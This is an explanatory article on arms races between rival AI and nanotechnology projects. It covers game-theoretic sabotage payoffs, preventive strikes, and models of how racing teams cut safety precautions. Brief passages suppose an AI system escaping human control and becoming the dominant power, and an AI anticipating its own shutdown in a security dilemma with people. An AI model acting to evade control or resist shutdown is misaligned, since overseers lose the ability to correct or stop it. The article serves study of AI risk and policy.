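# Competition and Sabotage Between Rival Technology Projects as a Route to Catastrophe

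## What the concern is and the ideas it rests on

Several projects, which can be research teams, companies or state programmes, may try to build the same powerful technology at once. Their contest is a race if finishing first brings a much larger reward than finishing second. In a race, each project has reasons to hurry, to skimp on precautions and to damage the others' work. The concern is that each of these choices can make sense for the project that makes it and still leave all the projects worse off than an agreement would have. A bad enough outcome would also harm people who took no part in the race.

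The reasoning applies to any technology with a large prize for being first, but most recent writing is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American belief that a race with China to build such systems is already under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire AGI first. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, this is worrying, because one side's mistaken belief that the other is racing is enough to start a race.

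### What a project can do about a rival

A team that fears a rival project can speed up its work by adding people, money or equipment. This need not hurt anyone, though it leaves less time to find faults.

A project can also cut precautions. This lowers its safety level, the share of possible precautions that it takes, so it reaches the goal sooner but with a higher risk of disaster. No project does this lightly, since it would also lose the prize if it caused a disaster. But precautions that were worth the delay when no rival was close may no longer be worth it when one is.

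Some ways of hindering a rival are lawful, such as export controls on equipment it needs. Sabotage, by contrast, is deliberate damage to a rival's project by insiders, cyberattack or force. Espionage differs from both because a spy takes information and leaves the victim's work intact.

The project can instead reach an agreement with its rival, which might involve exchanging safety findings, setting a shared pace, opening laboratories to inspection or merging the two efforts.

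People often recommend several of these courses at once. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The courses also affect one another. A project may feel able to take more care after setting its rival back, or may rush to finish if it expects sabotage.

### Accident, war and domination

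A race between rival projects could lead to three different catastrophes. First, the technology could do enormous harm that nobody intended. With advanced AI, the gravest such accident is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop it. Second, the rivals could go to war over the technology, before or after anyone has it. Third, one of them could win the race and use the technology, working as designed, to dominate everyone else.

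Rendall and colleagues divide the danger in nearly the same way, into being overtaken by a rival (domination from the loser's point of view), triggering a war, and losing control of AI. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might become the dominant power, in which case the same event would be both an accident and a conquest.

Reducing the risk of one of these catastrophes can increase the risk of another. A project that slows down alone is less likely to cause an accident, but its rival is more likely to win. Attacking the rival makes domination less likely but raises the risk of war. Merging all the projects ends the race but leaves a single body in possession of the technology. How a project weighs these risks depends on how much it fears a rival's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this fear with a number called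 enmity. It assigns a value of 1 to a project's own success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity to a rival's success. A project with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster, even if the rival's technology is safe.

### Nash equilibrium and three games

Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium to analyze where such choices lead. It is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party would gain by changing only its own. The outcome may not be good for any of them. The parties can reach it gradually, without calculating it, as each responds to the other's last move with a small move.

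In this model, two projects each choose once, at the same time, whether to sabotage the other or leave it alone. The numbers below show how good each project considers each outcome, with the chance of disaster included. Small changes in these numbers produce three well-known games.

| What the projects do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
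| Only one sabotages | 8 for the saboteur, 2 for the victim | 5 for the saboteur, 2 for the victim | 8 for the saboteur, 2 for the victim |
| Both sabotage | 3 each | 3 each | 1 each |
| Nash equilibria in definite choices | Both sabotage | Both hold back, or both sabotage | One sabotages and the other holds back, either way round |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story of two prisoners, questioned separately, who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Here, sabotage brings 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival sabotages. So both sabotage and get 3, although both would have got 6 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would still gain by breaking it. Cooperation needs something that changes the payoffs. If an outside body could detect every act of sabotage and impose a penalty worth more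 than 2, sabotage would bring less than 6 against a rival that holds back and less than 1 against one that sabotages, so holding back would be the better choice in both cases. Where no such body exists, repeated play can partly substitute for it, since each side may hold back now for fear that the other will retaliate later.

The payoffs change if sabotage raises the chance of disaster, perhaps because the injured project drops its precautions to catch up. The disaster would harm the saboteur too, so one-sided sabotage now brings it only 5. Holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back (6 against 5), while sabotage is still the best response to sabotage (3 against 2). This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Neither side wants to sabotage a rival it trusts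 to hold back, so cooperation requires only assurance, such as inspections, open communication and visible signs of restraint, rather than enforcement. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 2 + 4*p* on average and sabotage 3 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If the added danger also lowers the victim's payoff from 2 to 0, *p* must be above three quarters. Two projects that both prefer peace can therefore still sabotage each other because each doubts that the other will hold back.

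The original payoffs become a game of Chicken if mutual sabotage is ruinous and leaves each side with only 1, for example because reprisals escalate uncontrollably. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each side does best to sabotage if the other holds back (8 rather than 6) and to hold back if the other sabotages (2 rather than 1). Each project would like to be the one that sabotages unopposed, so each has a motive to commit itself first or to look reckless, and the worst outcome comes when both do so. The game also has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, sabotaging with probability two thirds. Both then sabotage four times in nine, and each side averages about 3.3, little more than half the 6 it would get from mutual restraint.

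Restraint in chicken has to rest on threats or on a bargain that both sides can enforce. If sabotage reliably brought sabotage in return, each side would be choosing between a payoff of 6 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual sabotage. But retaliating also hurts the victim, whose payoff falls from 2 to 1, so the attacker may not believe the threat. Proposals to deter racing face a similar difficulty. One is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it.

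Much of the disagreement about races is about these payoffs. Someone who thinks a rival's victory intolerable will not rate mutual restraint at 6, because restraint leaves the rival free to win. If that figure drops from 6 to 4, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The two projects may also have different payoffs. If one has those of the prisoner's dilemma and the other those of the stag hunt, the first will sabotage regardless, the second will respond with sabotage, and both will get 3. With the victim's payoff at 2, the peaceful project will sabotage even if it only thinks it more likely than not that it faces a rival of this sort.

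### Striking first, and the fear of it

Preventive and preemptive attacks look alike from outside but have different causes. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival, even one with no plans to fight, from becoming stronger later. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. Fear of such a strike makes cooperation fail in a stag hunt, and reassurance can relieve it. Reassurance does much less against a preventive motive because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself now not to use its strength later, even if its promises are sincere. Some economists use "preemption" to mean finishing or deploying a technology before it is safe in order to avoid coming second, but "premature launch" is a less confusing name for that.

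In a security dilemma, what one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe. The other side responds, and its response seems to confirm the first side's fear. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. Rendall and colleagues say a security dilemma could arise between states that pursue AI. One could also arise between people and an AI system, if people fear that the system will gain the upper hand and the system anticipates that they may shut it down.

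The idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, makes these fears especially sharp in a technology race. Analysts disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Rendall and colleagues report that some worry advanced AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the reply of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, while others expect espionage to erode any lead. If the doubters are right, the 8 in the table is too high and winning the race is worth less. But states act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make them quick to shoot in a crisis.

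### From nanotechnology to superintelligence

The idea that a shift in power can cause a war goes back to Thucydides. Writing on molecular nanotechnology applies it in some detail to projects racing for a single transformative invention. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of things by machines that position individual molecules. Some of these machines, called assemblers, would be able to copy themselves.

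K. Eric Drexler made the proposal widely known in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A late chapter considers the strategies open to the Western democracies for both nanotechnology and AI. The chapter argues that giving up the research would hand the lead to someone else. A worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify, because no natural line separates these technologies from ordinary biochemistry and computing, and because the dangerous products would be microscopic or just software. An all-out national effort could not stay secret for long, and the Soviet leadership would learn of it and fear a decisive weapon. That fear would give them a preventive motive, and depending on circumstances they might "choose to attack while they still could".

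Drexler did not think a balance of power would hold either. Countries had survived lags of several years in earlier technologies, but with self-copying machines or advanced AI, a lag of one day might be fatal. He took joint development seriously and argued that it might be no harder to negotiate than arms control, since verifying an arms control agreement properly would also put each side's experts inside the other's laboratories. Yet he did not think equal strength would bring safety, and compared it to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, where whoever shoots first removes the threat.

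Drexler's own answer was for the democracies to keep a lead large enough to proceed cautiously ("if we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic"), seem as unthreatening as possible, and use the time to build automatic defences that could not be used for attack. In the preceding chapter of *Engines of Creation*, he expects that a leading power that doubted the outcome of an arms race would use its strength to stop its opponents from catching up. A few pages later, he presumes that the opponents of strong democracies would see no advantage in attacking as long as nobody threatened their control of their own territory. But opponents who expected the leading power to stop them from catching up might feel threatened anyway.

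Five years later Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit told a story about the rivalry in "Policy and Prospects", a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991). Japan builds the first device and keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons. Europe and the United States follow, equally closed. Nobody is especially hostile, and all the powers have been at peace for years. But military planners have to judge capabilities more than intentions, and in war games they keep finding ways for the leader to make a safe first move against everyone else, while defences look possible but not in time. Commercial secrecy turns into military secrecy, and the story ends with the technology maturing in an arms race "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". In a companion scenario, researchers publish openly, the secret programmes fall behind for lack of discussion, and joint work lets every country see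 what the others are doing. "Policy and Prospects" presents both scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. The comparison is useful because the scenarios differ in secrecy but not in the technology or the absence of enemies.

The physicist Mark Gubrud gave the argument more structure in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference draft of the late 1990s. He borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy, that an arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage and that a crisis is unstable if moving first does. Self-copying factories would make the race unstable because they multiply exponentially. If each generation of machines doubles the total, a side that starts one generation late would be outnumbered two to one. With the fifteen-minute copying time that Gubrud mentions, an hour's delay would leave it outnumbered sixteen to one. A weaker state might therefore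 begin in secret and then feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it, and a stronger state that saw a challenger catching up quickly might attack to stop it.

Gubrud also considered sabotage. States have usually tolerated spying in peacetime. If tiny devices could both spy and disable weapons, a state that found them on its territory would not know whether it faced espionage or the start of a war. He doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead, but he thought the fear that one might was the most compelling reason to expect a race.

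Others took up the warning in the following decade. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed an unstable arms race between two nations among eleven risks of the technology, as KurzweilAI reported in *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). Mike Treder argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that the rough stability of Cold War deterrence would be unlikely to return, and that countries able to make everything at home would have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours. These warnings rest on reasoning rather than observation, and are only as sound as their premises about speed and the advantage of moving first. Gubrud conceded that there was no race to build assemblers because no one was close to building one, and assemblers of the kind Drexler described still do not exist.

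Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the main case and gave the problem its current name. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, which summarises his chapter on collaboration, a "race dynamic" may set in if several projects are close to success and the first will reap large benefits, with all sides sacrificing safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom also considered open hostilities, in which a project that sees itself falling behind may launch a preventive strike on the leader instead of waiting for defeat, and the leader, expecting this, may strike preemptively. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on his book, think such a strike especially likely if it became evident that the leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

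Bostrom argues that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, let projects share what they learn about keeping AI under control, make violent conflict less likely and spread the benefits more widely. He is more hopeful about it than Drexler, whose two gunmen would have developed their weapons together. The difference depends largely on whether the partners end up with separate weapons or a single system under common control. Separate weapons leave both with a reason to shoot first, which a shared system removes, provided that they can agree on who controls it.

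## How racing leads teams to cut safety

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modeled the race dynamic mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a year before Bostrom described it in his book. The short technical report, which introduced the enmity scale, analyzes how far teams will cut safety to finish first.

### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which stands for the talent, money and other resources that make it fast. Each also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's product works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the winner has a safety level of 0.7, everyone faces a 30% risk of disaster.

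As before, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team that drops from full precautions to none adds 1 to its score, so μ is the range of ability among the teams relative to the most that any team can gain by being reckless. If μ is 0.1, ability hardly matters, and almost any team can overtake almost any other by cutting corners. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by more than 3 points on average, and the weaker team will seldom overtake the stronger by cutting corners.

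The teams all choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and the model's prediction is the Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and his co-authors calculate it for three situations that differ in what the teams know about capabilities.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

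In an example with five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, all the teams start with full precautions. Each has a 20% chance of winning and places no value on a rival's success, so its expected payoff is 0.20. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 25% and its payoff to 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. The others have the same reason to cut, and once they all have, each is back to a 20% chance of winning but with a product that is only 90% safe, so its payoff is 0.18. Each team can still gain by cutting further, and this continues until safety has fallen to 0.4, where each team's payoff is 0.08.

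The general rule comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a very small cut, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which is *es*. The gain is therefore ε*es*/μ. The loss is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

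*s* = μ/(*en*), with a maximum of 1.

With five teams, the safety level is 2/5, as in the example, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With two teams it is 2/2, meaning both take every precaution and the risk is zero. Two teams are more careful because each has an even chance of winning, and so has more to lose from an unsafe product than a team with a one-in-five chance.

### When each team knows only its own strength

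A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' can decide how careful to be based on how strong it is. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, but a weak team's best chance of winning is to take more risks with safety.

Call the team's capability *x*. All *n* − 1 rivals are weaker with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. To find the equilibrium, suppose that every team sets its safety at the same fraction *k* of its capability. Scores are then (1 − *k*)*x*, and a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *k*) higher than its own. Its chance of winning rises by

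ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / [(1 − *k*)μⁿ⁻¹].

Each extra victory is again worth *es*, which is now *ekx*. The cost is the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, ε(*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. When gain and cost are equal, most of the terms cancel and leave *ek*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*. Solving for *k* gives

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 1, each team's safety is half its capability if two teams compete and a fifth if five do. The most capable team still wins. With μ at 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3 with two teams and 5/3 with five, so its safety averages 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The risk of disaster is therefore 33% with two teams and 67% with five.

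### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the lead of the best team over the runner-up, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to let the leader win as long as *es* is no greater than Δ. The leader can therefore be as careful as this condition allows, which gives

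*s* = Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1.

The risk depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. Suppose these are 1.6 and 1.2, with enmity again at 1 and μ at 2. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can see that its lead is only 0.4 and that its rival would score 1.2 by taking no precautions. It therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, which brings its own score to 1.2, and the risk is 60%.

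But knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead of 1.2, the lead is 1.2, and a leader that knows this can take every precaution. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would still run a 20% risk because its rival might be strong.

The table below shows the risk of disaster averaged over all possible draws, with μ at 2. The rows for an enmity of 0.5 come from the same formulas.

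| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These are useful for comparing one situation with another, but they are not estimates for any real technology, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for one.

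In all three situations, the teams give up safety but finish in the same order as if they had all taken full precautions, so the most capable team still wins. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and public information have an average expected payoff of 0.29 each, against 0.50 if both could commit to full precautions. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams which trust each other enough might agree to move away from the equilibrium, particularly when μ is low.

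### What makes the race more dangerous

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Overtaking a rival is worth *es*, so a team that minds losing less gains less by overtaking, and a team with zero enmity would never give up a precaution for speed. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

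Sharing the prize has the same effect. In a windfall clause, developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that such a promise changes the teams' choices in the same way as a reduction in enmity, since the winner keeps less and the loser gets some benefit from the donations. If enmity is 1, the winner gives away half of its prize, and the teams consider the donation only 20% as bad as a disaster, then by the paper's formula they will behave as if enmity were 0.56. For two teams with public information and a μ of 2, the risk falls from 42% to 25%. This assumes that the winner keeps its promise, though by then it may be powerful enough to break it.

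Adding teams usually raises the risk, for reasons that depend on what the teams know. Without information, each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being unsafe. With public information, having more teams tends to shrink the gap between the best two. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five when μ is 2.

Adding teams can lower the risk only when information is private. Each team cuts more safety when it has more rivals, but the best of five teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and strong teams are careful. The second effect is larger when μ is high. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% when μ is 5. Armstrong and colleagues still argue that merging teams helps in most situations, while splitting them would help only in very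 specific ones and would require someone to ensure that the separated teams did not remember one another's capabilities.

The least expected result is that more information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The risk is never higher when no team knows any capabilities, even its own, than when teams know their own or everyone's. At an enmity of 1, public information is also at least as dangerous as private information. For five teams, the risk in the table is 66.7% with private information and 67.2% with public information, but the gap grows with μ. At a μ of 10, the risk is 0.5% with private information and 22% with public information.

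With private information, only teams with a capability below 5 give up any safety, so the winner is unsafe only if all five teams are below 5, which happens in 1 in 32 races (about 3%). With public information, the winner is unsafe whenever the top two teams are less than 1 point apart, however strong they are, which happens in 41% of races. As μ grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ with private information but only in proportion to 1/μ with public information.

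Armstrong and colleagues note an exception when both μ and enmity (*e*) are low. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1 face a 56% risk with private information and a 42% risk with public information. The paper's formulas also make public information safer whenever μ is below *e* and *e* is below 1. Teams that would not greatly mind losing have some reason to let a rival win if they can see it is stronger, but if they cannot see its strength, they may cut safety to try to beat it. This suggests sharing information about capabilities when μ and enmity are both low and keeping it secret when either is higher, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

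Information here means knowing how capable a rival is, not having its technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which laboratories slow down if they publish all their findings immediately, because none of them can get ahead.

A high μ reduces the risk in all three situations. When μ is close to zero, ability has almost no effect on who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to abandon its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks adds little speed.

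### How much depends on the assumptions

The journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its abstract, Armstrong and colleagues make their recommendations conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models, and some of the results look more likely to hold up than others.

The assumption that matters most is that the team with the highest score always wins. If two teams are exactly equal and both know it, Δ is zero, so the formula gives a safety of zero and disaster is certain, even if the teams have almost no enmity. This is hard to believe of any real race. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the problem to a "cliff" in the payoffs. If an arbitrarily small lead secures the whole prize, a team can always give up a tiny amount of safety for a large jump in its chance of winning, and its rival then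 does the same. This incentive exists even if a team would much prefer a rival's safe success to a disaster.

Without the cliff, cutting safety can still benefit a team, but it no longer always does. The essay compares the percentage by which a small cut in safety lowers the team's chance of producing a safe product with the percentage by which it raises the team's chance of winning, each relative to its present value. The cut benefits the team if the first percentage divided by the second is smaller than the proportion of expected value that the team would lose if its rival won. For two equally safe teams, that proportion is the enmity. If a small cut lowers the chance of safety by 0.25% and raises the chance of winning by 0.4%, the ratio is 0.625, so the cut benefits only a team with an enmity above 0.625.

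A team's incentive to cut precautions also depends on how safe its rival is. If a team has an enmity of 0.2 and its rival is twice as safe, the rival's victory is worth, on average, 1.6 times as much to the team as its own victory (0.8 × 2). The team then has no reason to cut precautions to win and would do better to slow down.

The assumption that any lead guarantees victory also explains much of the finding that information raises risk. Uncertainty about a rival's strength makes a small safety cut less likely to decide the race, much as luck does, so it has less effect when luck already plays a large part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certain victory with a probability that rises with the lead. Under their formula, if a lead of a tenth of a point gave a 60% chance of winning, two equally capable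 teams with an enmity of 1 would settle at a safety of about 0.5 instead of zero. They found public information more dangerous than private information only when small leads are close to decisive and enmity is high. However, they also found that teams ignorant even of their own capability are at least as safe as teams that know it. The warning that information raises risk is therefore too broad, and the case for hiding capabilities from rivals is even weaker.

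The model has a single winner, but it allows the loser to get something. If coming second still brings a good share of the market, a rival's success is less bad and *e* is lower. Treating such a race as winner-takes-all therefore makes it look more dangerous than it is.

The teams also choose only once. Armstrong and colleagues allow that teams may reach the equilibrium in small steps, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. A real team might notice halfway through that its work had become frightening and stop cutting safety. It might also hold back on condition that its rivals did the same, which is impossible if each team chooses only once. This limitation affects the model's result about information most, because a team can respond to a rival's restraint only if it can see that restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed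 at every date. Gan reports their finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, which is nearly the opposite of the advice drawn from the one-shot model.

Another simplification makes the 2013 model too optimistic. It counts only the winner's safety, as if every other team stopped work when the race ended. In the example with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2 and private information, the teams choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6. If the loser also launches its product, and the two can fail independently, the chance that neither fails is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The risk of disaster then rises from 20% to 52%, even if neither team changes its choice. The teams would probably also choose less safety, since each would bear the full burden of its own precautions while its rival shared the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety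 counts for more.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that teams' enmity is equal and known. With public information, the leader's safety level depends on whether the runner-up wants to overtake, so the *e* in Δ/*e* is the runner-up's enmity. A leader with no enmity has to cut safety as much as a hostile one if a hostile team is close behind. Overestimating the runner-up's enmity also increases the risk. If the lead is 0.4 and the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, but if it wrongly believes the enmity is 1, it will choose 0.4, and the risk rises from 20% to 60%. Reassurance can therefore make a race safer even if no team's enmity changes, provided that the leader believes it.

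In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but in practice some safety work also makes a product more reliable or catches faults that would have caused delays later. Teams would do this work in any race, so the argument applies only to precautions that do slow them down. If there are few of these, cutting them brings little advantage and the race resembles one with a high μ. The model's trade-off is realistic if a serious disaster can be avoided only by waiting.

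The model's assumption that a team with full precautions cannot cause a disaster is more optimistic, because nobody may know how to reduce the risk of a new technology to zero. Suppose that even the best precautions leave a 10% chance of disaster, and that the chance of avoiding disaster at every lower level of safety is also multiplied by 0.9. All the payoffs are then multiplied by 0.9 too, so the teams make the same choices. With two teams, the risk rises from zero to 10% if they have no information, and from 42% to 47.5% if information is public. Ending the race could remove only the risk above 10%.

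The effect of enmity is the most robust to these changes. Enmity appears directly in the condition without the cliff, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes teams safer in any of their three information situations. The effect of adding teams is less consistent, since it already has an exception in the original model.

The model does not include sabotage. It assigns each team's capability at random before the race begins, and a team can change only its own safety level. A team cannot damage a rival's work, either to catch up or to widen its lead so that it can be more careful.

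## What changes when the race models are made more realistic

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose only once, but real projects can speed up, gamble or give up during the race. Models that include these choices give different results for when a race is most dangerous, and much of the difference depends on what a project does once it has fallen behind.

### Effort in patent races

Economists have modeled patent races since around 1980. In these models, the firm that finishes first gets the patent and the others get nothing. The models don't include disasters, so they don't cover safety directly. But they show when rivals work hardest, and a project that is working as hard as it can has little time for precautions.

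In the earliest models, each firm sets its research effort once and for all. Jennifer Reinganum extended them in 1981 and 1982 by letting firms vary their effort over time. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, found that some of her results depended on the unusual assumption that firms discount their future costs but not the future prize. When he dropped it, her model became equivalent, over a long enough period, to a much simpler one. Models of this type also leave out an essential part of a race, because a firm's chance of a breakthrough depends only on its present effort and its past work never puts it ahead.

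Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, gave the race a finishing line. Two players advance towards it in a series of moves, each responding to the other, without any element of chance. A player that can see it will lose gives up, because carrying on would only waste money, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. The outcome depends on how much each player values the prize, its patience and its efficiency, as well as its distance from the line. A player that starts behind can therefore win if it values the prize much more.

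Vickers also describes a companion model in which one player aims to stop the other from winning, which gives that player some strategic advantage. So a state that fears a rival's success may be hard to discourage even if it has little use for the technology.

When the models include some luck, the laggard no longer gives up completely. In one of Vickers's models, the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both players compete hard while they are close, but once one has a lead, both reduce their effort sharply, though neither stops. In another, the prize goes to the first player to complete a set number of stages, and effort is greatest when the players are close together and near the end. In the main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader also tries harder than the follower. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie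 (2025) ran laboratory patent races between randomly paired participants, whose average effort was highest when they were tied.

This suggests that a race becomes less intense when one project has a clear lead. But in these models, a project that is behind can only try harder. If it could also take a gamble that might put it ahead immediately, it would have a reason to stay in the race as long as it was not too far behind.

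### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives the laggard such a gamble. Two states are developing a technology that would give a lasting advantage to the first to use it successfully. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period it has some chance of rising a level, and it decides whether to launch and which version of the technology to use. More capable versions are more likely to win. Launching the most capable version a state can build carries a risk of disaster of δ₀, and launching a version one level below its knowledge carries a smaller risk, δ₁. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can launch without risk.

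Waiting therefore makes a launch safer but gives the rival time to launch first. A win is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a loss −*e*. This is the earlier enmity scale with 1 subtracted from every value. Because *e* is always below 1, both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

Suppose the states are tied at level 2 and both plan to wait for level 3. Each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −*e*/2. Let *p* be the probability that launching the least capable version ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. A state that launches it now replaces an expected loss of *pe*/2 with one of δ₁, so launching is worthwhile if *pe* is greater than 2δ₁.

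Suppose one state is at level 1, its rival is at level 2, and, for simplicity, the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. Launching replaces an expected loss of *pe* with one of δ₀, so the laggard will launch if *pe* is greater than δ₀. It has more to gain from launching than a tied state does, because its prospects are worse if it waits, but it also runs a higher risk, because it has to use everything it knows.

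In one example, Stafford and colleagues set δ₁ at 1% and δ₀ at 11%. If *p* is 14% and enmity is below about 0.14, everyone waits until the technology is safe. Between 0.14 and roughly 0.8, tied states launch early but a laggard does not, so the danger rises if the laggard catches up. Above 0.8 the laggard gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up, because it can then launch something equally capable at a risk of 1% instead of 11%. The leader may respond to the laggard's gamble by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

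So a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling. The reverse is true when enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance. In the 2013 model with public information, a bigger lead never increases the danger, because the laggard can be sure that a gamble will fail if the leader has left itself enough margin. In the model discussed here, a gamble always has some chance of success.

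In principle, outsiders could make a race with a desperate laggard safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice and think that reducing enmity may be better. In their model, greater enmity never lowers the danger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same.

A second result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. Making the most capable version safer can lead states to launch it when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker one. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the states never launch that version before mastering the technology if its risk is above about 20%, and always do if research brings the risk below 17%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster somewhere in the race more likely. Further improvement reduces the danger, because the states are already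 launching that version. They reach this point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies than between mild rivals.

Both results also held in numerical examples with more than two racers, with no completely safe level of knowledge, and with disasters that harm only the state that causes them. But where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, which assumes that the rivals coordinate on it. They also assume that the speed of progress is fixed. If a state could put more money into research when it fell behind, as firms do in the patent races, it might have less need to gamble.

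### How unsafe development spreads

In the models so far, each side works out its best strategy. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead mostly imitate those who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. Pairs of developers in a simulated population of 100 race over *W* rounds. They earn something in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. SAFE developers pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1. UNSAFE developers avoid that cost and move at a speed *s* greater than 1, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

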